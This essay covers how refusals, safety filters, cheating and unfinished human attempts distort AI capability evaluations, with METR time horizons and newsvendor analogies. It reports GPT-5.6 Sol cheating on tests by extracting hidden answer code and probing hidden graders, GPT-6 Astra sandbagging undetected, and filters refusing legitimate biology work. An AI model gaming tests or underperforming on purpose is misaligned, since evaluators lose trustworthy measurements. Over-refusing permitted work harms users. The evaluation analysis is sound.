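Many refusals are not the model's own decision. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, July 2026) tested refusals on biological research tasks. Fourteen experts adapted 61 routine tasks from published research and wrote 46 "red-team" tasks, which conceal a hazard in material such as an attached sequence file. Each of 16 configurations (a model plus the software that lets it use tools) attempted every task three times.

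Refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% on the routine tasks, which were legitimate work, and from 1% to 62% on the red-team tasks, which concealed hazards. Nearly every configuration refused the routine tasks more often. Most refusals came from filters that the providers run separately from the model. GPT-5.5's filter blocked 40% of the routine tasks, while the model refused 4%.

The 4% understates how cautious GPT-5.5 is, because the filter blocked some tasks before they reached the model. GPT-5.5 declined about 7% of the tasks it received. It might have declined none of the blocked tasks or all of them, so its own refusal rate on the full set is between 4% and 44%.

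Configurations that refused many routine tasks also refused many red-team tasks (correlation 0.91). Wintermute and colleagues take this as a sign that filters react more to surface wording, such as "pathogen" or "immune evasion", than to the hazard itself. This is bad for biologists, but it makes the missing results easier to handle. If a filter reacts only to the prompt, and the evaluator has the prompt, the gaps are ignorable once the evaluator compares tasks with similar wording. But if a model refuses after reasoning about the task, the refusal may depend on what that reasoning turned up, including how feasible the task is, so the gaps may not be ignorable.

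Readers also need to check the denominator of each percentage. Of the benchmark's 5,136 runs, 509 produced no usable output, and the refusal rates count such runs as not blocked. In a separate test, where models had to judge whether a task was acceptable, the pass rates exclude refused and failed runs, so they can be much higher than the share of all runs that ended in a correct judgment.

Refusal rates also depend on the model and on how the tester accesses it. In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) gave 19 models the same 141 prompts about protein design and found refusal rates from 0.1% to 94.6%. Changing the general instructions before the prompt shifted refusal rates by at most 6.7 percentage points for Anthropic's models, but by 27 to 87 points for three other companies' models. Half of the 18 leading models gave hedged, partial help on the riskiest prompts, which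 a log with only "answered" and "refused" can't represent. An attempt log should therefore record the access route and the instructions, and distinguish between a filter's block, a model's refusal and partial help.

### Refusals partway through a run

An agent may work for hours before it refuses or a filter stops it. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), a report on the model's safety tests, describes classifiers that monitor the model as it works and can stop an unsafe answer partway through. Even rare refusals add up in tasks with many steps. If each step has a 2% chance of triggering a refusal, a 50-step task has a 64% chance of at least one. Weidener and colleagues point out that one refusal can end the whole task.

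A run that ends in a refusal after 3 hours shows that effort to success, D, is more than 3 hours. In the gamma update, the run adds 3 to b and nothing to a, just as a wrong answer after 3 hours would. If a filter blocks the task at the start, the run adds nothing to a or b.

If the model succeeds at a rate of 0.1 per hour, refuses at the same rate, and never gives a wrong answer, it will succeed within 8 hours on 40% of runs as deployed. Without refusals, that share would be 55%.

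All this treats a refusal as an ordinary time limit, although the model or its filter chose the moment. As with a supervisor who halts runs, the refusal is ignorable only if the log contains everything that influenced that choice. If the model tends to refuse when it is stuck, treating the refusal as an ordinary limit makes the model look better than it is. A classifier that screens for dangerous output probably makes the model look worse than it is, because dangerous output is most likely when the model is close to finishing a dangerous task.

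Suppose that after 3 hours a run is equally likely to need 1 more hour or 20 more hours to succeed. The classifier stops 60% of the runs that need 1 more hour and 15% of those that need 20. A stopped run therefore has an 80% probability of having needed only 1 more hour. An evaluator who records only that it needed "more than 3 hours" will keep that probability at 50% and underrate the model.

### Rerunning until the model complies

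Wintermute and colleagues found that the same configuration could refuse a task on one run and accept it on another. A tester may therefore be tempted to retry after a refusal until the model complies, and to log only the last run.

A log that omits refused runs overstates how often the model succeeds as deployed. If the model refuses 80% of runs and solves the task in half of the others, it succeeds on 10% of all runs, but the success rate in the log is 50%.

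The 50% may also misestimate how often the model would succeed if it always tried, because the runs in which it complies can differ from the rest. Suppose the model recognises what a task is for in half of its runs. It would succeed in 60% of those runs if it tried, but it refuses 90% of them. In the other half it never refuses, and it succeeds 20% of the time because it has misunderstood part of the task. The model would succeed in 40% of all runs if it always tried, but it succeeds in only 24% of the runs in which it complies. More runs don't correct the estimate, because the model refuses in the same pattern each time.

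Some products retry automatically, and OpenAI lets GPT-5.6 users resend a blocked prompt to a less capable model. If evaluators switched models this way without recording it, they would attribute the result to the wrong model.

Repeated attempts make sense when the evaluator wants to know what a persistent attacker could get, as long as the log includes every try. A model that complies 20% of the time has an 89% chance of complying at least once in ten independent tries. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports jailbreak resistance as a function of the number of attacks. The model passes at n attacks only if none of them elicits unsafe help.

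### Results before and after safeguards

Rerunning and modelling are substitutes for testing a version of the model that doesn't refuse. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) argue in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* that companies should test each model with and without its safeguards and report both results.

Either result can mislead on its own. A model that refuses every dangerous request may still be very capable. It might be safe to offer through a monitored service, but publishing its weights (the numbers that make up the model) would be unsafe, because users could train it to stop refusing. A model that complies with every dangerous request may be too weak to do harm, but its developer will need better safeguards before releasing a stronger one. Bowen and colleagues add that testing with safeguards gives only a lower bound on what an attacker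 could achieve, because people keep finding new jailbreaks.

One practical objection is that detailed results on dangerous skills could help the wrong people, so Bowen and colleagues would let companies publish only whether a model crossed a threshold and give the details to government bodies. Another is that a version without safeguards may not exist, since developers often train skills and refusals together. The company would then have to build one, which may differ somewhat in ability from the released model.

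Bowen and colleagues reviewed company reports in early 2025 and found that few covered models both with and without safeguards. OpenAI did so for o1. Anthropic tested a "low-refusal" version but didn't say how often it still refused, and Google's dangerous-capability tests of Gemini 1.5 covered only the version with safeguards. Meta described some of its tests as "without guardrails", although the models still refused requests. Outside evaluators mostly had access only to released models.

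Access has since improved in some cases. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, received the final version of GPT-5.6 Sol and a version it calls "railfree". AISI tested GPT-6 Astra on its simulated network with cyber safeguards off. Anthropic tested the release candidate of Claude Opus 4.6 and several "helpful-only" snapshots, from which it had removed the safeguards and the training against harmful answers.

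Evaluators can also remove only some of the safeguards. In the system cards for GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reports tests of how the models handle unsafe requests with the outer filters off but the trained refusals still in place. These results don't measure how the product behaves for customers or what a model that never refuses could do.

OpenAI counts any remaining refusals in tests of dangerous biological skills as successes, to get a conservative upper bound on ability. In the example of 100 tasks, this gives a score of 80%. The rule is sensible for deciding whether a model is safe, because refusals can't then cause a low score. But it makes scores hard to compare over time. If the next model solved 30 tasks, failed 10 and refused 60, its score would rise to 90%, even if it were no more able than the first. A reader who also knows the number of refusals can work out the lower bound,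 which would fall from 40% to 30%.

### Runs disqualified for cheating

Sometimes a model passes a test by cheating, and the evaluator throws out the answer. In June 2026 METR reported that this had happened so often with GPT-5.6 Sol that it could not measure the model's abilities reliably. METR was estimating the model's time horizon on a set of software tasks, and it detected cheating at a higher rate than in any other public model it had tested with its standard agent software.

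METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others, it put exploits into its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests that would grade it.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
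| Counted as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

The choice of rule changes the estimate by a factor of at least 24, which is more than the factor of 8 spanned by the confidence interval under METR's usual rule. It also affects how the model compares with others. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* notes that METR's usual rule puts GPT-5.6 Sol about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos.

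These treatments correspond to the ones for refusals. Counting cheating as failure is right for a user who wants the work done within the rules. If the question is what the model could do honestly, a disqualified run is a missing result, because it doesn't show whether the model could have succeeded without cheating. Discarding those runs assumes that cheating was unrelated to whether the model would have succeeded. It also removed all the data for several of the long tasks that most affect the estimate, which is why the interval extends to 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time human work.

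Cheating is usually harder to detect than a refusal. Any cheating that METR missed counts as a success under all three rules, so even 11.3 hours could overestimate what the model can do without cheating.

METR considers none of the three figures robust. It still concluded that the model's software and research abilities were not far beyond those of other leading models, based on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. In Bayesian terms, METR relied on the prior and on other data because the likelihood depended too much on an arbitrary choice. The conclusion is reasonable, but this approach would make METR slow to recognize a model that broke the trend.

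Evaluators could learn more by closing the loopholes and running the affected tasks again. They should repeat every attempt at those tasks, because repeating only the disqualified ones would give the model a second chance on those while keeping its honest successes. Clearer instructions may also help, since METR believes that a task's wording affects how often models cheat. Record-keeping cannot reveal when a model deliberately underperforms, because the log shows only an ordinary failure. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra could do this undetected when testers pushed it to.

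## Time horizons: human testers who gave up and tests that were too easy

METR's time horizon estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol depended on how it scored cheating, but its time horizons also depend on missing results. METR gets its task lengths from human testers, some of whom gave up before finishing. Recent models also solve so many of the longest tasks that few failures remain to show the limits of their ability.

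### From task lengths to a horizon

METR gives each task a length t, the time a human expert would need for it, and assumes that a model's chance of success falls smoothly as t grows. In a note of March 2026, METR writes that chance as a logistic function of the logarithm of t, which simplifies to

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β).

Here h is the time horizon, since the chance of success is one half when t equals h. The slope β sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. A model with a horizon of 12 hours and a β of 0.6 would solve about 70% of 3-hour tasks and 30% of 48-hour tasks. Its horizon at 80% success would be 1.2 hours, compared with 3 hours if β were 1.

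Time Horizon 1.1, the suite METR used for most of 2026, has 228 tasks in about 80 families of similar tasks. Each model attempts each task several times. METR finds the h and β that make the observed successes and failures most likely, giving less weight to each task in a large family. To get a confidence interval, it repeats the fit on random resamples of the families, tasks and attempts.

The same formula describes L, the length of the longest task a model can complete, if L varies around a median of h. Each success gives only a lower bound on L and each failure only an upper bound, so METR needs both on tasks near h to estimate h well.

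A model with a 2-hour horizon may solve some 2-hour tasks every time and fail others every time, rather than having an even chance at each. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always solved about a third, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

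For most tasks, METR pays professionals in software, machine learning or cybersecurity to do the work, generally with the same instructions as the AI. The task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts (the nth root of the product of n times). If nobody attempted a task, or nobody succeeded, a researcher estimates its length, sometimes with an expert's help.

### Testers who gave up

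Three people try a task. One finishes in 3 hours, another in 5, and the third gives up after 8. METR would record the task's length as the geometric mean of the two successful times, √(3 × 5), or 3.9 hours. The third attempt shows that the task would have taken that person more than 8 hours, but the calculation leaves out this right-censored observation.

If the third person had finished at the moment of giving up, the geometric mean would be 4.9 hours, so the mean for all three must be higher. To estimate how much higher, the evaluator needs a distribution of human times. METR found in its March note that about 80% of testers come within a factor of three of a task's true length. It models the logarithm of a tester's time as normal with a standard deviation of 0.78. Under that distribution, the censored likelihood is highest when the typical time is 5.9 hours.

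| Treatment of the person who gave up | Typical time for the task |
|---|---|
| Left out, as METR does | 3.9 hours |
| Entered as finishing at 8 hours | 4.9 hours |
| Entered as "more than 8 hours", Kaplan-Meier median | 5 hours |
| Entered as "more than 8 hours", exponential curve | 5.5 hours |
| Entered as "more than 8 hours", log-normal curve | 5.9 hours |

If one of three human attempts at a task fails, leaving it out makes the task seem between a fifth and a third shorter. The formula for success uses only the ratio of task length t to horizon h, so if every task were really 1.5 times as long as METR recorded, every horizon would be 1.5 times as long too. Leaving out human failures therefore makes an AI look worse than it is, because the tasks it solved seem shorter than they were, while leaving out the AI's own failures has the opposite effect.

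Human testers often failed long tasks. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*, a post on the forum LessWrong, uses the logistic curve that METR fitted to its human testers. On that curve, the testers' success rate falls to about 22% on the longest tasks. By the standard METR applies to AI, the testers had a shorter 50% horizon than GPT-5.

If only the fastest 22% of people finish a task because everyone else runs out of time, the geometric mean of the successful times is about 35% of the time a typical person would need. This is an extreme case, because many testers failed for other reasons, and the lengths of most of METR's longer tasks are estimates that don't use failed attempts.

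In late November 2026, ErnestScribbler's *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* worked out how much the failures matter across the whole suite. METR's analysis treats each human time as exactly known, though some rest on very few attempts and some on a researcher's estimate. The reanalysis treats the times as uncertain and carries that uncertainty through to the horizons and their growth rate.

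| Change to METR's analysis | Effect |
|---|---|
| Taking failed human attempts into account | Horizons rise by 28% to 47% |
| Including the uncertainty in human times | Confidence intervals widen by 14% |
| Shifting all human times by the typical spread between people | Horizons move by a factor of 2.3 either way |
| Any of the variations tried | Doubling times move by less than 10% |

Counting the failures would raise a 12-hour horizon to 15 to 18 hours. This correction is modest compared with METR's own intervals, which often extend a factor of two in each direction. It equals about two months of progress at the recent rate, with horizons doubling every four months.

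The doubling time does not change because it depends on the ratios between models' horizons. Making every task 40% longer multiplies all the horizons by 1.4 and leaves their ratios unchanged. The trend would change only if the error were larger for long tasks than for short ones.

ErnestScribbler describes one way this could happen, which the published data cannot rule out. METR may have given its harder tasks to stronger testers, who would finish them faster than the testers who timed the easy ones. Suppose this halved the recorded length of the longest tasks and left the short ones unchanged. Models that appeared to progress from 10-minute tasks to 10-hour tasks would have reached 20-hour tasks, which is 6.9 doublings instead of 5.9. A measured doubling time of seven months would really be six. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed to check.

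### Why the testers stopped

In a January 2026 note, METR explained that it left out the failures because testers often failed for reasons unrelated to the task. It conceded that counting a failure after X hours as "more than X hours" would increase the measured lengths.

The reply plausibly describes what happened, but it supports a different treatment from the one METR chose. If a tester stopped after X hours because of a family emergency, the interruption is ignorable, like a computer crash at a known time, and the tester's time should be recorded as "more than X hours".

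Leaving out unfinished attempts makes the time estimate too low if slow testers are more likely to drop out than fast ones. Ordinary interruptions have this effect because longer attempts have more time to be interrupted. If half of all testers would finish a task in 3 hours and the other half in 15, and there is a 10% chance in each hour that something unrelated ends the attempt, about 73% of the fast testers finish but only 21% of the slow ones. The geometric mean of the successful times is then 4.3 hours, but it would be 6.7 if every tester had finished.

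METR's rule would be right if the irrelevant reasons took effect at the start. A tester who misread the instructions, or who never made a serious attempt, might fail regardless of how long the task would have taken. METR considers its human success rates weak evidence because the testers lacked good incentives, so poor motivation is a real possibility. But unmotivated people may also quit when a task turns out to be long. In that case quitting suggests the task is long, and even "more than X hours" understates its length, as it does when a supervisor halts a run that looks hopeless.

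The right task length also depends on whose time METR wants to measure. If the person who gave up after 8 hours lacked a necessary skill, no amount of time would have been enough. In that case, 3.9 hours may be a fair length for people who can do the task, although it is wrong for the whole group of professionals that METR hired. METR says that its testers are skilled but that top engineers, such as those at AI laboratories, would be faster. A laboratory estimating how much of its own staff's work a model could do should prefer the shorter times, and an ordinary employer should prefer the longer ones.

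The LessWrong post shows how much an estimated horizon can depend on the testers' motivation. It proposes a different horizon, the longest task on which a model is more reliable than METR's testers. For Claude Opus 4.5 this is 444 billion minutes, or more than 800,000 years, because the fitted curves for the model and the testers are almost parallel and cross far beyond any task in the suite. If well-motivated people would do about twice as well as METR's testers on the longest tasks, the same calculation gives 35.9 minutes. The post doesn't take the first figure literally and concludes that METR needs better human data.

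Recording why each tester stopped would settle much of this. Analysts could then leave out false starts and, in the likelihood, treat an interruption as a lower bound on the time needed to finish and a wrong answer as a competing way for the attempt to end.

### When the hardest tasks are too easy

Failures by the human testers change the scale on which METR measures a model. If the test is so easy that a model solves every task, there are no model failures to put an upper bound on L, so the best-fitting horizon is infinite.

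METR has been close to this position since early 2026. In January, METR (2026) enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take people 8 hours or longer from 14 to 31, which narrowed the confidence intervals for recent models. Within weeks it measured Claude Opus 4.6. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports a time horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, counted 19 software engineering tasks estimated to take people more than 8 hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time.

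The upper end of that interval is 5.5 times the estimate, and the lower end is less than half of it. No task in the suite was longer than 30 hours, so the suite could not directly test a claim about 66 hours. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its public page and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. The 71-hour and 270-hour estimates that METR obtained for GPT-5.6 Sol in June by changing how it scored cheating are both far above that threshold.

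Near the ceiling, the estimate depends heavily on the slope. If a model's success rate on 8-hour tasks is known, METR's formula uses the slope to find the task length at which success would fall to one half.

| Success rate on 8-hour tasks | Horizon if β = 0.6 | Horizon if β = 1 | Horizon if β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 8 hours | 8 hours | 8 hours |
| 60% | 16 hours | 12 hours | 10 hours |
| 80% | 81 hours | 32 hours | 16 hours |
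| 90% | 312 hours | 72 hours | 24 hours |

The slope doesn't affect the time horizon of a model that succeeds on half of the 8-hour tasks, but it changes the horizon by a factor of 13 for a model that succeeds on 90% of them. Since the suite has few harder tasks, METR has to estimate the slope mostly from shorter ones.

Because of this, changing failures into successes can lower a model's estimated horizon. In its March note, METR took the results for Opus 4.6 and counted every failure on a task shorter than 15 minutes as a success. The estimated horizon at 50% success fell from 12 hours to 9, while the horizon at 80% success nearly doubled, to over 2 hours. A steep logistic curve predicts almost no failures on very easy tasks, so even a few such failures make the fitted curve shallower, which moves the 50% point further out.

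METR also fitted other curves to the same results. Some were variants of the logistic, such as one with the same slope for every model and one that caps success at 99.5% to allow for occasional blunders. Others had thicker tails or assumed very little about the curve's shape. For Opus 4.6, the choice among reasonable methods changed the 50% horizon by a factor of about 1.5 and the 80% horizon by a factor of 2. Most of the alternatives gave a lower 50% horizon than the standard method.

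To compare the curves, METR left out one family of tasks at a time and checked how well each curve predicted the results for that family. The logistic with a common slope did best, and several others, including the standard logistic and a Weibull curve, did about equally well. Because this check covers only the measured range, it can't show which curve is right for a 100-hour task.

A mistake that METR corrected in March had a similar effect. Its software had penalised steep slopes, which is equivalent to using a Bayesian prior centred on a slope of zero, where task length makes no difference to success. METR had no good reason to use that prior. Removing the penalty lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. It affected earlier models less, because they had failed enough tasks for the results to outweigh the penalty.

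METR thinks task selection matters more than the choice of curve. About 15% of the tasks were public, and excluding them cut Opus 4.6's time horizon from 12 hours to just over 7. The model had done very well on a few long public tasks that involved optimising machine learning code. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR suspects the drop simply shows how much a few tasks can affect the estimate.

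Errors in the human times also distort the results more near the ceiling. METR found that 80% of researchers' estimates fall within a factor of four of the true length. Overestimated tasks tend to end up among the longest on the list, so the longest tasks are probably shorter than recorded. To gauge the effect, METR added noise to the task lengths, measured how far the horizons rose, and extrapolated back to zero noise. This suggested that the horizons of leading models should be about 30% lower, though METR couldn't rule out any reduction from zero to 60%.

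That correction has the opposite effect to the one for testers who gave up. If both were accurate and independent, they would almost cancel, leaving horizons between 10% lower and 3% higher than METR reported. But they may overlap, and each is uncertain enough that the true horizon could still be well above or below the published one.

### What a solved suite supports

A Bayesian evaluator can still learn something from a suite that a model has solved. Suppose a model attempts ten 16-hour tasks once each and succeeds at all of them, and β is 1. If the evaluator initially considers horizons of 8, 16, 32, 64, 128 and 256 hours equally likely, they should then assign a 98% probability to a horizon of at least 64 hours. The updated median is 256 hours, the highest value considered.

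If the evaluator had also allowed 512 and 1,024 hours, the probability of at least 64 hours would have been 99%, but the median would have moved to 512 hours. The median depends almost entirely on how far the prior extends, which hardly affects the lower bound. An evaluator should therefore report the lower bound, along with the slope it assumes. With a β of 2 and the original six values, the probability of at least 64 hours is 96%.

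Evidence from outside the suite can provide a rough upper limit. In January, Cotra forecast that the longest horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours. After seeing Opus 4.6, she raised her guess to more than 100 hours, provided anyone could still measure it. She based this on the pace of progress and on examples of agents completing very large, well-specified programs. Starting from 12 hours in February, a doubling every four months gives 68 hours by December, and a doubling every seven months gives 32, so exceeding 100 hours would require either faster growth or a starting horizon above 12 hours.

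The trend in time horizons is of limited help. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fits four models of progress to the Time Horizon 1.1 results. All four fit past results about equally well but give very different forecasts.

Even within the measured range, doubling a task's length does not always add the same amount of difficulty, although METR's formula treats every doubling as equal. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) refitted the results of 26 AI models on 228 tasks, using a flexible curve to convert human time into difficulty for AI. The curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to METR's straight line elsewhere. Progress from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than progress from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Fithian's horizons also predicted held-out results better than the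 standard horizons did. Difficulty could level off again beyond 30 hours, and no result from this suite would show it.

### Longer tasks and matters of judgment

METR published new results on 20 November 2026 that supersede the figures from the spring. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, tested public models on skills that could speed up AI research. In the rest of the title, they write that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

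Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an account in MIT Technology Review, reports that METR added some tasks it estimates would take people far longer than any in the original suite, and others that are more open-ended. METR still rates difficulty by how long people take. It found that some capabilities continue to improve exponentially, but that models remain weaker at tasks requiring judgment than at coding.

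Models can fail again on longer tasks, so the results once more contain upper bounds on L, but the task lengths are less reliable. Hiring several professionals to spend weeks on one task is expensive, and METR already relied more on estimates for its longest tasks than for its short ones. If estimates for the new tasks are as rough as the old ones, a task listed at 100 hours could easily take anywhere from 25 to 400.

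Independent errors of that size would partly average out over many tasks, but a shared error would not. If researchers consistently estimated long tasks at twice their true length, progress would seem to speed up as models began to complete those tasks. In its January note, METR raises this as a possible explanation for the apparent acceleration in 2025, crediting the point to METR's Tom Cunningham.

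The models looked much less capable on the open-ended tasks. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, told MIT Technology Review that the results did not surprise him and that a fuller understanding would take much more work.

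When a model fails every attempt, the test has hit a floor, the opposite of a ceiling, and gives only an upper bound on the model's ability. More failed attempts lower that bound. With a flat prior, ten useless designs would leave a 5% chance that the model produces a useful one more than 24% of the time. With fifty useless designs, the 24% would fall to 6%. Neither bound measures how close the designs came to being useful, or how much the model would have to improve to produce some useful ones.

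These tasks also show why a time horizon for one kind of work is hard to apply to another. Developers can train models by trial and error on coding and mathematics because a computer can check the answers, but it can't check a choice of research direction. In its January note, METR reports that horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software. It adds that all the tasks in its suite were self-contained, whereas most projects that take people months involve working with others.

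Cotra doubts that the measure will still make sense for very long projects. A one-hour debugging job is hard to divide among several people, but a team can split most year-long software projects into pieces of a few weeks. A model that could reliably do 80-hour tasks might make steady progress on a project of any size if other models could divide the work and keep good records. Cotra expects this to work for some projects and fail for others, because dividing up the work itself requires understanding the whole project. One of her colleagues has proposed measuring a task by the calendar time a large team would need to finish it. On that scale, a year of work that a team could finish in three weeks would count as a three-week task.

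## Choosing budgets and tasks that hide less

Evaluators usually set the limits and pick the tasks themselves, so they can decide in advance how much their records will leave out. A newspaper seller makes a similar decision when choosing how many papers to stock each morning. A larger stock risks more unsold papers that day, but it lets the seller see more of the demand and order better later. A seller who learns from sales should therefore stock more than would be best for that day alone.

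Lugosi and colleagues trace the first proof of this result to a 1982 paper on firms in a competitive market. *Stalking Information* (Lariviere and Porteus, 1999) confirmed it for demand in the newsvendor family. *The Censored Newsvendor and the Optimal Acquisition of Information* (Ding, Puterman and Bisi, 2002) extended it to general families of demand curves.

Suppose a new stand will open for two days. The same number of people will want a paper on both days, either 10 or 20, and the seller thinks the two equally likely. An unsold paper costs 3 euros and a missed sale costs 1 euro.

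| Stock on day one | Expected cost, day one | Expected cost, day two | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 papers | €5 | €5 | €10 |
| 11 papers | €6 | €0 | €6 |

Ten papers is the best order for a single day, but the stand sells out whether demand is 10 or 20, so the seller learns nothing and faces the same uncertainty on day two. If the seller orders eleven, demand of 10 leaves one paper unsold, which costs 3 euros, and demand of 20 means nine missed sales, which cost 9 euros. The seller can then tell what demand is from whether a paper is left over, and order exactly the right number on day two. The eleventh paper adds 1 euro to the expected cost of day one and saves 5 euros on day two.

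A seller who could count the customers turned away would have no reason to buy the eleventh newspaper. Ding and colleagues show that a seller who observes lost sales can treat each day as a separate problem.

### How much the extra stock is worth

The benefit is much smaller when demand varies a lot from day to day. Take exponential demand and the gamma prior used earlier, with a = 2 and b = 10, and let an unsold paper cost 1 euro and a missed sale 3. The best order for one day is then 10 papers. If the seller orders y papers on day one, the expected costs in euros are

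day one: y − 10 + 400/(10 + y)

day two: 17.6 + 23.8/(10 + y).

The second formula averages over what the seller might learn. If the seller sells out, a = 2 and b = 10 + y, and the best order for day two costs 2b on average. If the seller sees the full demand D, a = 3 and b = 10 + D, and the best order costs 0.88b on average.

The day-two cost falls as y rises, so the best order over both days is 10.6 papers, slightly above 10. It lowers the total expected cost from €38.81 to €38.79. If the seller could see every lost customer, the total would be €37.62. Counting lost customers is therefore worth about 70 times as much as ordering extra papers to learn about them.

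Besbes, Chaneton and Moallemi (2022), in *The Exploration-Exploitation Trade-off in the Newsvendor Problem*, found a similar pattern in a large grid of cases, with horizons of up to 100 periods. They compared the best possible policy with that of a short-sighted Bayesian seller, who updates on sales but always orders what is best for today. The short-sighted seller's costs were at most 0.6% above the best for Weibull demand with k = 0.5, which varies a great deal, and at most 3% above it for k = 3.

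The gap came close to 10% only when the seller knew very little about the typical level of demand, demand barely varied around that level, and unsold stock was expensive enough that the seller ordered little and often sold out. The stand with 10 or 20 customers meets all three conditions. Besbes and colleagues also found that hiding lost sales always cost significantly more than being short-sighted about them, so they advise firms to focus on recording lost sales.

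They also prove that, under very general conditions, the short-sighted seller eventually learns the right order. A seller who aims to meet demand on three days in four will, in the long run, sell out on one day in four. If orders settle at some level, that level must be the right one, because no other fixed stock would sell out that often.

Some recent work is more favourable to experimenting. *Thompson Sampling for Repeated Newsvendor* studies a seller who draws a demand rate at random from the posterior and orders as if that rate were correct, so uncertainty sometimes leads to a large order. In its simulations, this seller did better than the short-sighted one. Mukherjee, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning for Data-Driven Censored Inventory Control*, found the same for a method that uses a generative model to fill in the missing demand.

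Part of the disagreement comes from how the gap is measured. Besbes and colleagues measure it as a share of total cost, most of which is unavoidable when demand is random. The other two papers count only the cost beyond what a seller who knew the demand distribution would pay. A saving of 1% of the total cost can be a large part of that excess.

The result also changes when unsold goods keep their value. Chen and Plambeck (2008), in *Dynamic Inventory Management with Learning About the Demand Distribution and Substitution Probability*, prove that the best stock is then often below the short-sighted level. The best stock is still higher when lost sales go unrecorded than when they are recorded, so the incentive to learn still favors stocking more.

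The success of short-sighted sellers shouldn't reassure AI evaluators much. These sellers need to know only one point on the demand curve, and their orders settle around it. An evaluator who routinely limits a model to 10 million tokens may need to know what it can do with 100 million, and nothing in the routine will lead the evaluator to raise the limit that far.

### What a few full observations add

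Kumar and Mouchtaki study sellers whose records come from stock levels they can no longer change. They measure a policy by its regret, the amount by which its expected cost exceeds that of a seller who knows the distribution of demand. They then take the worst-case regret over all distributions in which demand never exceeds a known maximum.

If past stock was always below that maximum, some regret remains however long the record is. Suppose demand never exceeds 100 papers, and the stand always stocked 70 and sold out on 30% of days. Those days may have had 71 customers or 100, and the sales records would be identical. If a missed sale costs 80 cents and an unsold paper costs 20 cents, the right stock is 71 papers in the first case and 100 in the second. Stocking 80 loses about 2 euros a day compared with the right stock in either case, and more days of sales at a stock of 70 would not reduce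 that loss. Stocking 100 papers for one day has a 30% chance of showing which case is true, and doing so for five days has an 83% chance.

Kumar and Mouchtaki calculate the worst case exactly for several policies. The table below covers 50 observations, most with stock at 80% of maximum demand and the rest with stock at the maximum, where the seller sees demand in full. A missed sale costs four times as much as an unsold unit. The Kaplan-Meier policy estimates the demand curve from the record and orders the best stock for that curve.

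| Fully observed demands among the 50 | Worst-case regret, Kaplan-Meier policy | Worst-case regret, Kumar and Mouchtaki's own policy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.043 | 0.032 |
| 1 | 0.033 | 0.018 |
| 2 | 0.026 | 0.011 |
| 5 | 0.017 | 0.010 |

Replacing one of the 50 observations with a full one cuts the Kaplan-Meier policy's regret by about 23.5%, and replacing five cuts it by about 61%. Kumar and Mouchtaki's own policy, designed to minimise the worst case, does better. With five full observations, its regret is about 5% above the lowest that any policy could guarantee if all 50 demands were fully observed.

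More observations at the old stock level add little by comparison. Without any full observations, the Kaplan-Meier policy stops improving after a few tens of samples. In a second example, one seller stocks 70% of maximum demand for 95 observations and the maximum for 5, while another stocks 90% for all 100. They get about the same guarantee, but the first seller needs about a fifth less stock in total.

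These benefits depend on handling the censored observations correctly. Kumar and Mouchtaki also tested a policy that treats each sales figure as the true demand. Under that policy, censored observations outweigh the few full ones as they accumulate, and adding data can make the orders worse. When the policy had a fixed amount of stock for gathering data, the best plan in their calculations was to use it all on full observations. An evaluator whose log omits the limits and censoring flags is in a similar position, and a few runs with a very generous limit may be more useful than hundreds of short ones.

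### Dividing a fixed number of tokens

An AI evaluator can apply the same idea by running many attempts at the usual token limit and a few at a much larger one. Suppose a model succeeds at a task on 20% of attempts within 10 million tokens and on 50% within 100 million. The evaluator doesn't know these rates and has a billion tokens to estimate them. For simplicity, the table counts every attempt as using its full limit, although successful attempts stop earlier.

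| Plan | Standard error at 10 million | Standard error at 100 million | Chance of seeing a success that took over 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 runs at 10 million | 4 points | No estimate | 0% |
| 50 runs at 10 million, 5 at 100 million | 5 points | 20 points | 83% |
| 20 runs at 10 million, 8 at 100 million | 8 points | 16 points | 94% |
| 10 runs at 100 million | 13 points | 16 points | 97% |
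| 28 runs at 10 million, with 8 of the failures continued to 100 million | 8 points | 14 points | 98% |

The calculation uses the Kaplan-Meier method. Every run helps estimate the chance of failing within the first 10 million tokens, but only the long runs show what happens afterwards. With N runs in total, m of them long, the squared standard error at 100 million tokens is about 0.0625/N + 0.1875/m. For the last plan, where every long run has already failed at 10 million tokens, the second term is 0.15/m.

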